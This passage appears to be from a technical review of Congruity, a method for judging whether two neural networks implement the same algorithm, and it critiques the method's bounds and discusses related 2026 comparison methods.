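If the implementations are points on a line, with $I_1=\{0,1,2\}$ and $I_2=\{1,2,4\}$, the compressions are 2 and 3. The distance between the interpretations is 2, because the point 4 is that far from its nearest neighbour in $I_1$.

A detailed interpretation has few implementations and low compression. A complete description of a circuit may have only that circuit as an implementation, while "turn the input into the right answer" describes every network that solves the task and has the highest possible compression. Sun and Toneva prove that equivalence means only equal outputs unless one fixes the level of detail. In part of their proof, they imagine a larger network that runs both models side by side and averages their identical answers. Each model's circuit is a valid abstraction of this network, however different the two circuits are.

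In Congruity, the allowed alterations determine how detailed the comparison is. Altering only unused heads preserves the whole circuit. If a researcher also allowed version A of the XOR network to become version B, the comparison would be at a level where both simply detect "exactly one on". Congruity avoids naming an algorithm, but researchers still have to decide which changes leave the algorithm the same.

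Sampling enough versions may also take a lot of computation. Sun and Toneva give a formula for the number of alterations needed to estimate compression. If the implementations fell into 100 equally likely groups, 95% confidence would require about 760 alterations. The IOI experiment used ten versions of each model.

### The upper and lower bounds

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the distance between interpretations to the distance between two models' representations. The upper bound is

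$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta.$$

The distance between the interpretations is at most the sum of their compressions, the distance between the representations, and several error terms. $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the models' outputs. $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ bound the error when a linear map predicts a model's output from one of its layers, or the layer from the output. $\omega$ accounts for what is lost in going from a circuit to its representation.

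The lower bound applies if the interpretations are within $\varepsilon$ of each other:

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)+1}.$$

A change in the circuit can change the representation by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ times as much. The bound is supposed to mean that if the representations differ by more than the errors can explain, the algorithms must differ too.

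But the lower bound is trivial. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves, from the same assumptions, that $d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)$ is never more than $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$. The numerator therefore can't be positive, so the bound adds nothing to the fact that a distance is at least zero. This happens because the paper requires that a linear map can predict each layer from the output. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are small, the layers contain little information beyond the output, so two models with similar outputs must have similar representations. Version B of the XOR network has hidden units that distinguish left from right, which its output does not, so its $\delta$ would have to be large.

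The upper bound is valid but loose. In the example on a line, the compressions alone add up to 5, while the true distance is 2. The bound could show that two interpretations are nearly the same only if the implementations of each interpretation were very similar to one another.

A third result concerns $p_1$, the share of rounds in which model 1's versions are closer to each other. It gives the lower limit

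$$p_1\ge 1-\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\Big(\mathbb P[d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_1^{\star})>\kappa_1+\varepsilon]+\mathbb P[d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2)<d_{\text{interp}}-\varepsilon]\Big),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_1^{\star}$ come from two versions of model 1 and $R_2$ from a version of model 2. As stated, this can't be right. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, both probabilities are zero, so $p_1$ would be 1 for every pair of models, including two with the same algorithm, for which it should be 0.5. The argument works if $\kappa_1+\varepsilon$ is no larger than $d_{\text{interp}}-\varepsilon$. With that condition, it covers only interpretations that are further apart than any two implementations of the first. The case for Congruity therefore depends mainly on its experiments.

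### How far Congruity avoids architecture-native parts

The score needs only activations and linear maps, and does not refer to attention heads, neurons or running states. The theory treats a model as a general network of causes and effects. In principle, someone could use the score to compare a Transformer with a Mamba model, but all the models in the experiments are Transformers, so nobody has shown that this works.

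Making the versions requires knowledge of a model's parts. In the IOI experiment, these were attention heads, and researchers had already found the circuits. Sun and Toneva argue in an appendix that a full circuit is unnecessary, because it is enough to identify parts that are individually unimportant, which is much easier. But a part that is unimportant on its own may matter once other parts are altered, as with GPT-2's backup name movers and its later MLPs. Altering several such parts together could change the mechanism or break it.

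A Mamba model would need different alterations from a Transformer. Changing part of a running state could move the activations by a very different amount than changing an attention head, which would affect the score even if the algorithms were the same. The formal distance between interpretations has a related problem. It compares implementations within one architecture, so researchers would have to decide whether to look for Mamba's algorithm in Transformers or the Transformer's algorithm in Mamba models.

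The alterations also cover only a small part of the set that the principle describes. Sun and Toneva say in their conference slides that suitable perturbations should make one equivalent model "look like" the other, but changing unused heads in Pythia-160M cannot give it more layers or move its name movers elsewhere. In the permutation experiment, the networks with the same algorithm had different architectures and weights, so good results there do not show that the method works with ten slightly altered copies of one model.

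Like linear alignment maps, congruity's linear maps can also miss variables that a model stores non-linearly. Sun and Toneva note that the activations could be transformed non-linearly before they are compared, but researchers would again have to decide how flexible the transformation may be. Even a reliable score would not identify the algorithm, so someone would still have to interpret one of the models.

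### Related methods since Congruity

No later study appears to have applied Congruity, but other researchers have worked on the same question. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare models from their weights, without test inputs. Their measure, tensor similarity, equals 1 exactly when two models compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. It can therefore detect differences that ordinary inputs don't reveal. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Tensor similarity detected the change, but measures that used only clean images did not.

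The method works only on models that replace the usual non-linear steps with multiplication. It also tests for the same function and not the same algorithm. For example, a network can multiply two numbers directly or use

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\big[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\big].$$

Tensor similarity would be 1 for these two networks, although their intermediate steps differ.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies which claims about a mechanism a limited number of experiments can establish. It builds a recurrent network and a feed-forward network with identical output probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. No number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

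For a claim that an experiment can settle, they prove a minimum average cost of

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false claim. $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates the actual network from the nearest one for which the claim is false. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $D^*=0.01$, the minimum is about 300 trials. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. Congruity has no comparable guarantee for a claim that two models share an algorithm, although the claims that He and colleagues certified in language models are about particular parts, such as how many attention heads carry an answer.

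They also compared GPT-2 Small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on IOI. GPT-2 Small needed three heads to carry the answer and each of the others needed two, but some of the others also needed three when the threshold for successful swaps was 95%. In one model, the number of heads needed went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Applying Congruity to these five models would show how much the score falls when only the random seed changes, which is the baseline missing from the comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia.
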